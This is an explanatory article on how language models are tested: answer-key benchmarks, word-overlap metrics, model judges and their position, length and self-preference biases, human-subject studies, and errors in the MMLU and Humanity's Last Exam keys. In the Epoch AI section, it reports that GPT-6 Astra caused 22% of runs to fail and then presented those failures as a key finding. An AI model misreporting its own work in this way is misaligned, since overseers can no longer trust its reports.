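# Testing language models with human subjects, and the limits of automated scores and crowd-made labels

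## Ways of testing a language model, and what each one measures

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to reply to the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with such a model. Developers, academics and government institutes test these models to choose between them, find faults before release and track progress from year to year. They call this testing evaluation and do most of it without the people who will use the model.

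Someone might type into a chatbot, "I've had a headache since yesterday and it's getting worse. Should I be worried?" Each of the common testing methods would turn that message into a different test.

### Six tests of one request

The most familiar method is to measure accuracy against an answer key. It needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The benchmark's builders would replace the worried person's message with a question, their own or one from a medical exam, that gives a patient's age, symptoms and history and offers four possible next steps. They would store the letter of the right step as the reference label, which many papers call "ground truth". A program compares the model's letter with the label and reports the percentage of matches. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading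 conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used only exact matching. The question's writer has already worked out which facts matter, but the worried person left most of those facts out of the original message.

A free-form reply can't be scored by matching a letter, as a multiple-choice answer can. One older solution is to ask an expert for a reference answer and count the words and phrases that the model's reply shares with it. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed the best-known measure of this type for machine translation, on the premise that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Suppose a doctor's reference answer recommends rest, water and a visit to the surgery if the pain lasts. A reply that gives the same advice in different words would lose marks.

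A model judge is a second language model that scores the output of the first. It can accept different wordings of the same answer. The tester writes instructions, such as to award a point if the reply asks how suddenly the pain began, and the judge applies them. The judge can also choose between two replies. The scoring standard comes partly from the tester and partly from what the judge learned in training.

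On Chatbot Arena, a public website, the person with the headache could type the same message unchanged. Two unnamed models reply side by side, the visitor votes for the better reply, and the site ranks models by these votes. The question at least comes from someone who may want the answer. But visitors vote before acting on what they read, so the votes don't show what happened afterwards.

All four methods can stop at a single reply, but a doctor would ask questions about some complaints before answering. A multi-turn test has several exchanges, in which later messages depend on earlier ones. To run many such conversations at low cost, testers have another language model play the user. For example, they might tell it to report a headache that began yesterday and to mention that it also has a fever only if asked. They then score the result with an answer key or a model judge. Liao and Xiao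 (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, place this method midway between benchmarks and studies with real users, in both realism and cost. They caution against simulations whose designers do not state what they have left out of real behaviour. How well simulated users stand in for real ones also needs to be measured.

The sixth method is human-subject evaluation, in which researchers have people use a model and measure what they do, decide, learn or feel. Researchers might give several hundred adults a description of the headache, let half of them consult a chatbot and the rest use whatever they normally would, and record whether each person decides to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay in bed. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers have tested computer-written text, would ideally study real patients asking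 about their own health. A study with people can still depend on a reference label, because somebody has to say which decision was right. But it yields a user-with-model score, which is the result a person reaches with the model's help, whereas a benchmark gives the model the whole task directly and yields a model-alone score.

| Method | Who supplies the task | Who supplies the standard of success | Does anyone observe a person's outcome? |
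|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a key | Benchmark builders, often from an existing exam | The author of the key | No |
| Word overlap | Benchmark builders | The author of the reference answer | No |
| Model judge | Benchmark builders, or stored messages from real users | The author of the instructions, and the judge model | No |
| Public votes | The visitor | The visitor's preference | No, only the vote |
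| Simulated user | The tester writes the part and a model plays it | A key or a model judge | No |
| Study with participants | Researchers, or participants with a problem of their own | Experts, a test, or the participants' own reports | Yes |

### Annotators and participants

Researchers use "human evaluation" to mean two different activities. In one, annotators label or rate text, such as a model's replies, and researchers use their judgments to assess the model. In the other, participants use the model, and researchers measure the participants' own behaviour or outcomes. The two roles are easy to confuse because annotators and participants may both be crowd workers, who are paid by the task through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

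In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) use US research-ethics law to distinguish data about a worker from data that only comes from one. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people, defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. When workers mark the parts of speech in a sentence, the researchers learn about the sentence. In another study that Kaushik and colleagues describe, each worker wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender, so the data were about the workers.

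They argue that the first group should be treated as extra hands on the research team. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. The same task should not become a different kind of activity when somebody else does it. Some ethics boards disagree and count any interaction that produces publishable data as human subjects research. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli et al., 2021) points out that a study's purpose also matters, since annotators may become human subjects when the question is how people annotate. For example, a nurse who rates the headache reply as safe is an annotator if the study is about the reply, but a participant if it is about how nurses judge safety.

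The distinction between annotators and study participants matters for measurement as well as ethics. A tester who uses people as instruments wants them to agree and tends to treat disagreement as error, whereas in a study of participants, the differences between people may be the main finding. An annotator also judges replies to other people's problems, such as a headache the annotator doesn't have. Chatbot Arena's voters fall in between, because they ask their own questions but do an annotator's job when the site uses their votes to rank models.

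*Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim et al., 2024) defines a "human interaction evaluation" as an assessment of human-model interactions that covers "the process and/or the outcome of a human engaging with a model". It contrasts this with static evaluation, which may still use prompts that people wrote and ratings from crowd workers. The process is the record of messages, clicks and edits, and the outcome is, for instance, the decision that the person made. In the headache example, the process might show that the person never mentioned a fever, and the outcome might be that they stayed at home. The term is slightly broader than human-subject evaluation because it also includes the analysis of stored conversations from everyday use, for which nobody recruits participants.

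### Construct validity and ecological validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that no one can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the problems require reasoning and cover enough of its range. Questions from an exam that forbids calculators would cover too little of that range, because the examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

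*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. For each test question x with reference label y, a scoring rule ℓ compares the model's answer f(x) with y and gives, say, 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The measurement is the mean of these values, which is the model's error rate.

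The most modest inference from a benchmark score is that the model will make errors at about the same rate on new questions of the same kind. This is justified if the questions are independent of the model, so that nobody has trained it on them, are drawn independently and at random from one population, and are numerous enough. A medical benchmark could meet all three conditions and still only predict performance on more exam questions. Messages from people with headaches are a different population, and applying the score to them requires assumptions for which the benchmark provides no evidence.

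Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of real use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) gives an example of a mismatch that is easy to overlook. Testers usually send questions to a model through an API, a connection for other programs, whereas most people use the model inside a finished chatbot product, so the context differs even when the questions are identical.

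The API paper and Liao and Xiao both take their account of ecological validity from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, but they list its dimensions differently. Liao and Xiao list the context, the materials and the human response, meaning how well the measurement represents what people actually do. The API paper lists the content that goes into the model, the task the model performs and the context. This version suits automated tests but omits the human response.

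### Why automated testing became the norm

Automated scoring grew out of DARPA's need to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had paid for ambitious work on translation and object recognition that fell far short of its promises. In the late 1980s, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which competing teams worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and their systems were then tested on data the teams had not seen. *More than Marketing?* (2024) credits this approach with letting researchers measure progress far more often and with setting clear goals that made it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

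Careful studies with users were rare at the time. Reiter counts 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on natural language generation, and none included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Authors argued for their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds. By 2000, papers at the same conference used human ratings, automatic metrics and studies of people performing tasks, but by 2010 human evaluation had become unusual at the wider field's main conferences.

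Papineni and colleagues explain that developers of translation systems needed to know the effect of daily changes, but human judgement took weeks or months and required labour that could not be reused. An automatic score costs almost nothing to run again and is calculated the same way for every system. Researchers still disagree about how the move to automatic scoring affected their field. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior academics recalled an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA grants required no deliverables, but another researcher said that comparing results on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas".

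Official guidance still gives the same reasons for automated testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that these tests cannot meet every aim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide cites scale and consistency across models as reasons to automate. It also warns that deciding to automate can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score, and advises testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

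Liao and Xiao think the choice of test should depend on its purpose. They consider a cheap test acceptable for a first academic paper on a new algorithm, but they think an organisation acts irresponsibly if it runs only cheap tests on a model it releases widely. Studies with people are slower and more expensive, so few would propose running them for every daily change.

### The case for testing with users

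*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey from May 2026, makes the broadest recent argument for involving users in testing. It argues that benchmarks steer research, so developers have little reason to improve qualities that no benchmark measures. Most benchmarks imitate exams and reduce complicated behaviour to one number, while people use models as collaborators or as tools within a longer piece of work. The survey therefore favours tests of the work itself, including "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model do a task together and the evaluator scores the joint result.

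Ziems and colleagues sort evaluations into three levels, which cover the model's output, people's experience of the model, and its effects on society. They place crowd workers' ratings on the first level, alongside ratings by model judges. On this view, hiring people to grade replies does not make a test human-centred, because annotators and actual users can judge the same model differently.

This argument is about what evaluators should value, and it does not establish how often an automated score would mislead them. The survey itself acknowledges that model judges generally agree with human experts on some tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues give reasons to expect benchmarks to overstate some harms and understate others. A benchmark may show that a model produces falsehoods but do little to predict harm if users notice and reject them. Other harms may appear only when a person and a model influence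 each other over a conversation, and a static test would miss those.

Defenders of benchmarks argue that a test could aim at general abilities such as reasoning, much as an IQ test does, and leave particular uses aside. Liao and Xiao respond that designers of educational tests check scores against how well people later do in study and work, and that benchmarks for models need the same kind of evidence. Much of the dispute is therefore empirical.

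The scoring formula averages over the questions in a benchmark, so the score may not reflect how well a model meets users' needs. It also treats the reference label y as correct, though the label may be wrong. In the usual benchmark, f(x) is one answer to one message, which may not show the quality of a whole conversation.

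## Scoring open-ended answers by word overlap or by another model

Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, so testers need a scoring rule that gives partial credit. For about twenty years researchers mostly relied on word overlap, but many now have another model judge the answers.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Both of the best-known overlap scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, the translation metric from 2002, measures precision, or how much of the answer also occurs in the reference. For each length n it computes

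pₙ = (n-grams in the answer that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the answer)

An n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word gains nothing. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. Without the penalty, a system could raise its precision by writing only the few words most likely to appear in the reference.

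ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for testing summaries, measures recall, or how much of the reference the answer covers:

ROUGE-n = (n-grams in the answer that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the reference)

A variant called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps, and combines precision and recall.

Suppose someone on the blood thinner warfarin asks about adding ibuprofen, and the stored reference answer is "no do not take it with warfarin". The answer "yes do take it with warfarin" shares 5 of its 6 words with the reference, along with 3 of its 5 two-word runs, 2 of its 4 three-word runs and 1 of its 3 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of these fractions, 0.54, by a penalty of 0.85 for being one word shorter than the reference, which gives about 0.45. ROUGE-1, the share of the reference's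 words that appear in the answer, is 5/7, or 0.71. The safe answer "avoid combining those two drugs" scores 0 on both because it shares no words with the reference.

BLEU was designed to be used with several references per sentence and totaled over a whole test set, which evens out some chance differences in wording. A second reference such as "avoid combining those two medicines" would raise the safe answer's score, but it would not lower the dangerous one's.

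### Overlap scores on conversation

By the mid-2010s researchers were using BLEU to score chatbots. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, checked whether the scores matched people's opinions. They chose 20 conversations from Twitter, where most were casual, and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. For each conversation they gathered five possible next messages. One was a random message from elsewhere in the data, three came from different chatbot systems, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a university computer science department rated how reasonable each message was from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two whose ratings agreed too little with the rest.

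The researchers then computed the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings, which is 1 when both put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Twitter, BLEU with runs of up to two words reached 0.36 and ROUGE reached 0.12. On Ubuntu, they reached 0.04 and 0.05, and the researchers could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. When they split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets, so the volunteers were not rating at random.

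Conversation is hard for these metrics because a good reply can differ widely from the stored one. In one of their examples, a speaker suggests seeing a movie, and the stored reply turns the idea down in favour of "something active". A chatbot reply that accepts and mentions a film about Turing is also good, but its BLEU score is 0.

Even the modest correlation on Twitter depended partly on punctuation and very common words. When Liu and colleagues removed them, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The usual four-word version had a correlation of 0.34, but only four answers scored above a billionth. The rest of the correlation came from smoothing, which uses a small constant to keep the geometric mean above zero when there are no long matches.

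They also tried metrics that compare the meanings of words, using numerical representations learned from large amounts of text. On Ubuntu, these metrics separated some chatbot systems by wide, statistically significant margins, but their scores had no measurable relation to the volunteers' ratings. A metric can therefore rank systems consistently without measuring what people think of the answers.

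The study was small, its chatbots are now obsolete, and each conversation had only one reference reply. It is weak evidence against using BLEU in translation, where a sentence usually has fewer acceptable versions than a remark has acceptable replies. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, recommended the metric for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that translate in similar ways, but not for comparing very different ones. Two versions of the same system probably lose about as much credit for harmless rewording, so the difference between their scores can still be informative. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on chatbots that only turn a fixed plan into a sentence, but did not test this.

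### How a model judge works

Liu and colleagues suggested training a model to score replies using the whole conversation as context, but worried that this might be no easier than building a good chatbot. Large language models made this kind of scoring practical, because a model that can write a reply can also follow instructions to grade one.

The tester writes a prompt that contains the user's message, the answer to be graded, the grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. In rubric scoring, the judge checks one answer against a list of criteria, and the score is the share of criteria the answer meets. For the warfarin question, the criteria might be that the answer advises against the combination, mentions bleeding and suggests talking to a pharmacist, and the answer beginning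 "yes" would fail all three.

A judge can also give a single mark, say from 1 to 5. Whole numbers produce many ties, so *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a study of GPT-4-era models, averaged the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 would give 4.4.

To find out whether a judge is any good, testers have people grade a sample of the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts on which judge and person agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

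κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person approves 20% of items and a judge approves 50%. If they decided independently, they would agree on half of the items. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.3. Researchers often use the Spearman correlation for marks on a scale. Both measures are more useful when compared with the agreement between two people, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people who disagree among themselves.

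The best-known evidence for model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairwise verdicts, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Model judges are also far easier to use at scale than human annotators. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra et al., 2025) describes one dataset that needed 200 annotators to rate about 37,000 replies and another that needed more than 7,000 annotators for 40,500 conversations. A model judge could process either dataset in a small fraction of the time.

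### Position, length and self-preference

High average agreement can hide systematic errors such as position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Testers can run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

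Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra text adds. The same 2023 study padded answers by adding reworded copies of their lists. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time and GPT-4 about 9%, so a stronger judge can be much less prone to this bias than a weaker one. Newer models have long since replaced these two, so their rates are weak evidence of how a judge in use today would behave. Soroka and colleagues still list both biases among the problems of judges, along with verdicts that change when the tester rewords the prompt.

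Another reported bias is familiarity bias, a preference for text that the judge model can easily predict. It may help explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, because a model can easily predict its own phrasing. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *AI Research Briefs*, GPT-4 chose model-written product descriptions over human ones in 87–88% of cases, and model-written abstracts of scientific papers in 77%.

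Such figures don't prove bias by themselves, since the model's version might be better. A study of hiring tried to rule this out by controlling for résumé quality. Its 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), put self-preference over human-written résumés at 68% to 88% across major models. The February 2026 revision lowered the range to 67–82%, according to FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants.

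Self-preference matters most when the judge and one of the tested models come from the same company or model family. Using several judges from different developers helps only if the judges make different errors.

### People and judges on personalised replies

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) found that several models made the same error. Personalisation means adapting a reply to what a chatbot knows about its user. The study split it into three steps: inferring facts about the user from old conversations, choosing the facts that matter for a new request, and using them in the reply. It tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

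Real users supplied only the 550 conversations, which came from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. The new requests came from a separate dataset. Three crowd workers from Prolific did the rating, so they were guessing what would suit somebody else. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the person receiving a personalised reply should ideally be the one to judge it.

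In the first step, Llama-3.3-70B listed facts about 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users from three synthetic datasets. The annotators doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real. In over half of the problem cases, the model overgeneralised, such as by inferring from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In others, it mistook details in a fictional cover letter for facts about the user's own career.

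In the second step, people and models answered the same yes-or-no question nearly 4,000 times: should this fact about the user affect the reply to this request? Each annotator said yes to about 20% of the facts, while the models said yes to 40–60%. Average agreement (κ) was 0.43 between two annotators and 0.60 between two models, but only 0.30 between a model and an annotator. The models' agreement with one another was therefore a very misleading sign of accuracy. Over 60% of the facts that the models marked as relevant were judged irrelevant by a majority of annotators. The models were still better than automatic measures of text similarity at finding the facts that people thought relevant.

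In the third step, each of the five models wrote personalised replies using facts that most annotators had approved. The annotators and the models compared each personalised reply with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores meant a preference for the personalised reply. The annotators found the personalised reply no better than the generic one in 54.6% of their ratings.

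| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model judge rated personalisation more highly than the annotators did. Zhang and colleagues write that the proprietary judges, Claude and GPT, were closer to people than the open-weight ones, but in their table Llama's ratings correlate slightly better with the annotators'. Llama also gave by far the most inflated ratings. Llama would therefore be a poor guide to whether personalisation helps at all, though it might be somewhat useful for ranking personalised replies.

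The correlations look less bad when compared with the annotators' agreement with one another, which was only 0.33. That comparison favours the judges, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. Even so, part of the gap between judges and people exists because people themselves disagree on the question.

Some judges seem to have rewarded visible signs of personalisation. Several open-weight models gave higher scores to replies that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...". For the annotators, the difference was only 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored such replies 0.39 points lower, and it also wrote them least often. Across the five models, how often a model mentioned such facts in its own replies had a correlation of 0.90 with how much it rewarded them as a judge. Five models are very few for a correlation,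 but the pattern suggests that a model's own writing style can affect how it grades.

Training on the annotators' decisions helped with the first two steps. The small model Qwen3-4B agreed with the annotators on only 27% of the facts it marked as relevant, and training raised this to 61%. When scoring the quality of the finished reply, trained models reached a correlation of only about 0.3, no better than the stronger judges without such training.

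### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

The personalisation study used crowd workers, who had no stake in the replies. The research group Epoch AI instead had models do its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) explains that the group did this because an employee's work is often untidy and has no clear ending. Testers tend to avoid such tasks because they want benchmarks they can run quickly and automatically.

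*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first full round in October. The tasks included graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and each score was the share of rubric items the work met. Only a score of 100% would have made it acceptable to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that the report existed and contained a result would have missed this. Epoch had, however, removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

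These two models were close in both hand grading and benchmarks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's work, including the successors to these two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The successors had the top scores on the index, but none of the six met the employee standard.

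These are a few kinds of work at one organisation, and another employer might set a lower standard. But the index compares models with one another, so a top score doesn't show that an employer could accept a model's work without corrections.

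## Errors and convenient choices in the MMLU answer key

MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) chose this format in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate".

University students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from material freely available online, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, exercises from undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options. The tester shows the model up to five solved examples and then the new question, and counts the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

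Random guessing would score 25%. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% and crowd workers from Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8%, using top exam results where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere.

### What a listed answer can measure

One MMLU question describes a 33-year-old man who bled during surgery for thyroid cancer. It gives three blood results from after the operation and asks which damaged vessel would explain them. A model needs anatomy and some reasoning to answer, and it is marked correct if its choice matches the letter in the answer key. Thousands of such questions can also expose gaps in a model's knowledge. GPT-3 scored 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry, barely above chance.

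The question's writer has already chosen the relevant facts, as in the exam version of the headache message. If the man asked a chatbot why his fingers were tingling, he might want an explanation, or he might be deciding whether to go to hospital tonight. MMLU gives no credit for noticing that a request is vague, asking for a missing fact or working out what the person wants.

MMLU's answers are convenience-chosen labels, reference labels that testers use because they were easy to obtain rather than because they represent the task or the people concerned. They are better suited to testing textbook knowledge than to testing how well a chatbot would help a particular patient.

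### Re-checking 5,700 questions

Copying questions from the web also introduced mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 100 random questions from each subject and published the result as MMLU-Redux. Fourteen of the researchers did the annotation. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the key. They looked for each question's original source or, if they couldn't find it, for evidence in textbooks and on official websites. They could also mark a question as needing more expertise.

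Three annotators worked on the same five error-prone subjects to check how reliable their judgments were. Their agreement on whether a question was faulty, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology, out of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
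| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% | 33 |
| Any fault | 6.49% | 57 |

The overall estimate weights each subject by its size. Virology was by far the worst subject, but it accounts for only 166 of the 14,042 test questions, so it has little effect on the estimate.

Many faults look like copying errors. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the reader never sees. It is harder to explain why, in a formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, since they mean the same thing. Some questions also leave out context that changes the answer. For example, questions on professional law assume US law without mentioning it.

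### The score ceiling

A model that is always right loses a point whenever the key is wrong. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key and a the share that the model really answers correctly. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, then

score = (1 − w) × a + w × (1 − a) / 3

The first term counts correct answers to questions with a correct key, and the second counts mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. If w is 6%, a model that is always right scores 94%, and one that is right 98% of the time scores 92.2%. The better model still scores higher, so wrong keys alone don't necessarily reverse a ranking.

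Ambiguous questions can do so more easily. Suppose two models answer every sound question correctly, but 6% of the questions have two defensible answers. One model picks the keyed answer on half of these questions and the other on a sixth of them, so they score 97% and 95%. The gap comes entirely from which defensible answers each model picked, and adding more questions of the same quality would not remove it. With MMLU's 14,042 test questions, chance variation in a score near 94% is only about 0.4 points either way, so a two-point gap would look statistically significant.

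MMLU's real ceiling is somewhere between about 93.5% and 98%, rather than a definite 94%, because the 6.49% error rate includes every kind of fault. A model that was always right would lose points on most of the 2% of questions that have a wrong key or no correct option, but it could still match the key on many unclear questions. In virology, where 37 of the 100 sampled questions had a wrong key or no correct option, the ceiling would be roughly 63% at best. The highest virology score among the ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared was 60%, which was close to the maximum even though it looks like a poor grasp of the subject.

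A model can exceed the ceiling if it has seen the answer key during training. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues noticed that some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggested memorisation as a possible cause. But most of the faulty questions in those two subjects had several correct options, so a model could match the key on them without having seen it.

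### Wrong keys in a harder exam

Once leading models passed 90% on MMLU, their scores had little room left to improve. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions. A question went to human review only if several leading models had failed it.

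This rule kept the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, the rule keeps 190 of those and nearly all of the 50. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%, and the human reviewers have to catch them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

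After release, the maintainers offered a bounty for reports of significant errors, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) announced in April 2025 that they had removed every correctly reported error. Models' scores stayed about the same.

That July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its agents and outside experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid.

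The maintainers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from the rule for counting an error. They also said that experts often disagree about difficult health topics. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the maintainers later started HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to feedback.

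A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong keys. On the text-only questions, seven models gained 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points from the revisions. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3%.

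Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking was one of the seven models, but it gained only 8.2 points. A more general concern is that they used models' answers to help find and repair faults. Experts made the final decisions, but some of the gain could still come from changing keys to match answers that models tend to give.

Wrong keys can also make models look overconfident. If a model is 95% sure of a correct answer and the key is wrong, the test records a confident mistake. Calibration error measures the gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Across the full set it fell from 45 to 36, so bad keys explain part of its apparent overconfidence but not most of it.

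### Finding suspect questions by statistics

Experts can't easily re-check every benchmark by hand. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' past results to decide which questions experts should read first. They start from an assumption that testers make whenever they summarise a benchmark by its average score, which is that all the questions measure one ability. In the simplest model of such a test,

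P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. It follows that models that answer one question correctly should also tend to do better on the others. If weak models get a question right and strong models get it wrong, something may be amiss with the key.

Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, each with results from 40 to 91 models, and had reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. The 84% measures how well the method picks out bad questions, and the error rate of the whole benchmark can be far lower.

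MMLU-Redux had found only one fault per 100 questions in each of clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Two licensed medical professionals who read the flagged questions from these subjects found various problems, including missing photographs and an answer key implying that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. The 6.49% estimate may therefore be too low.

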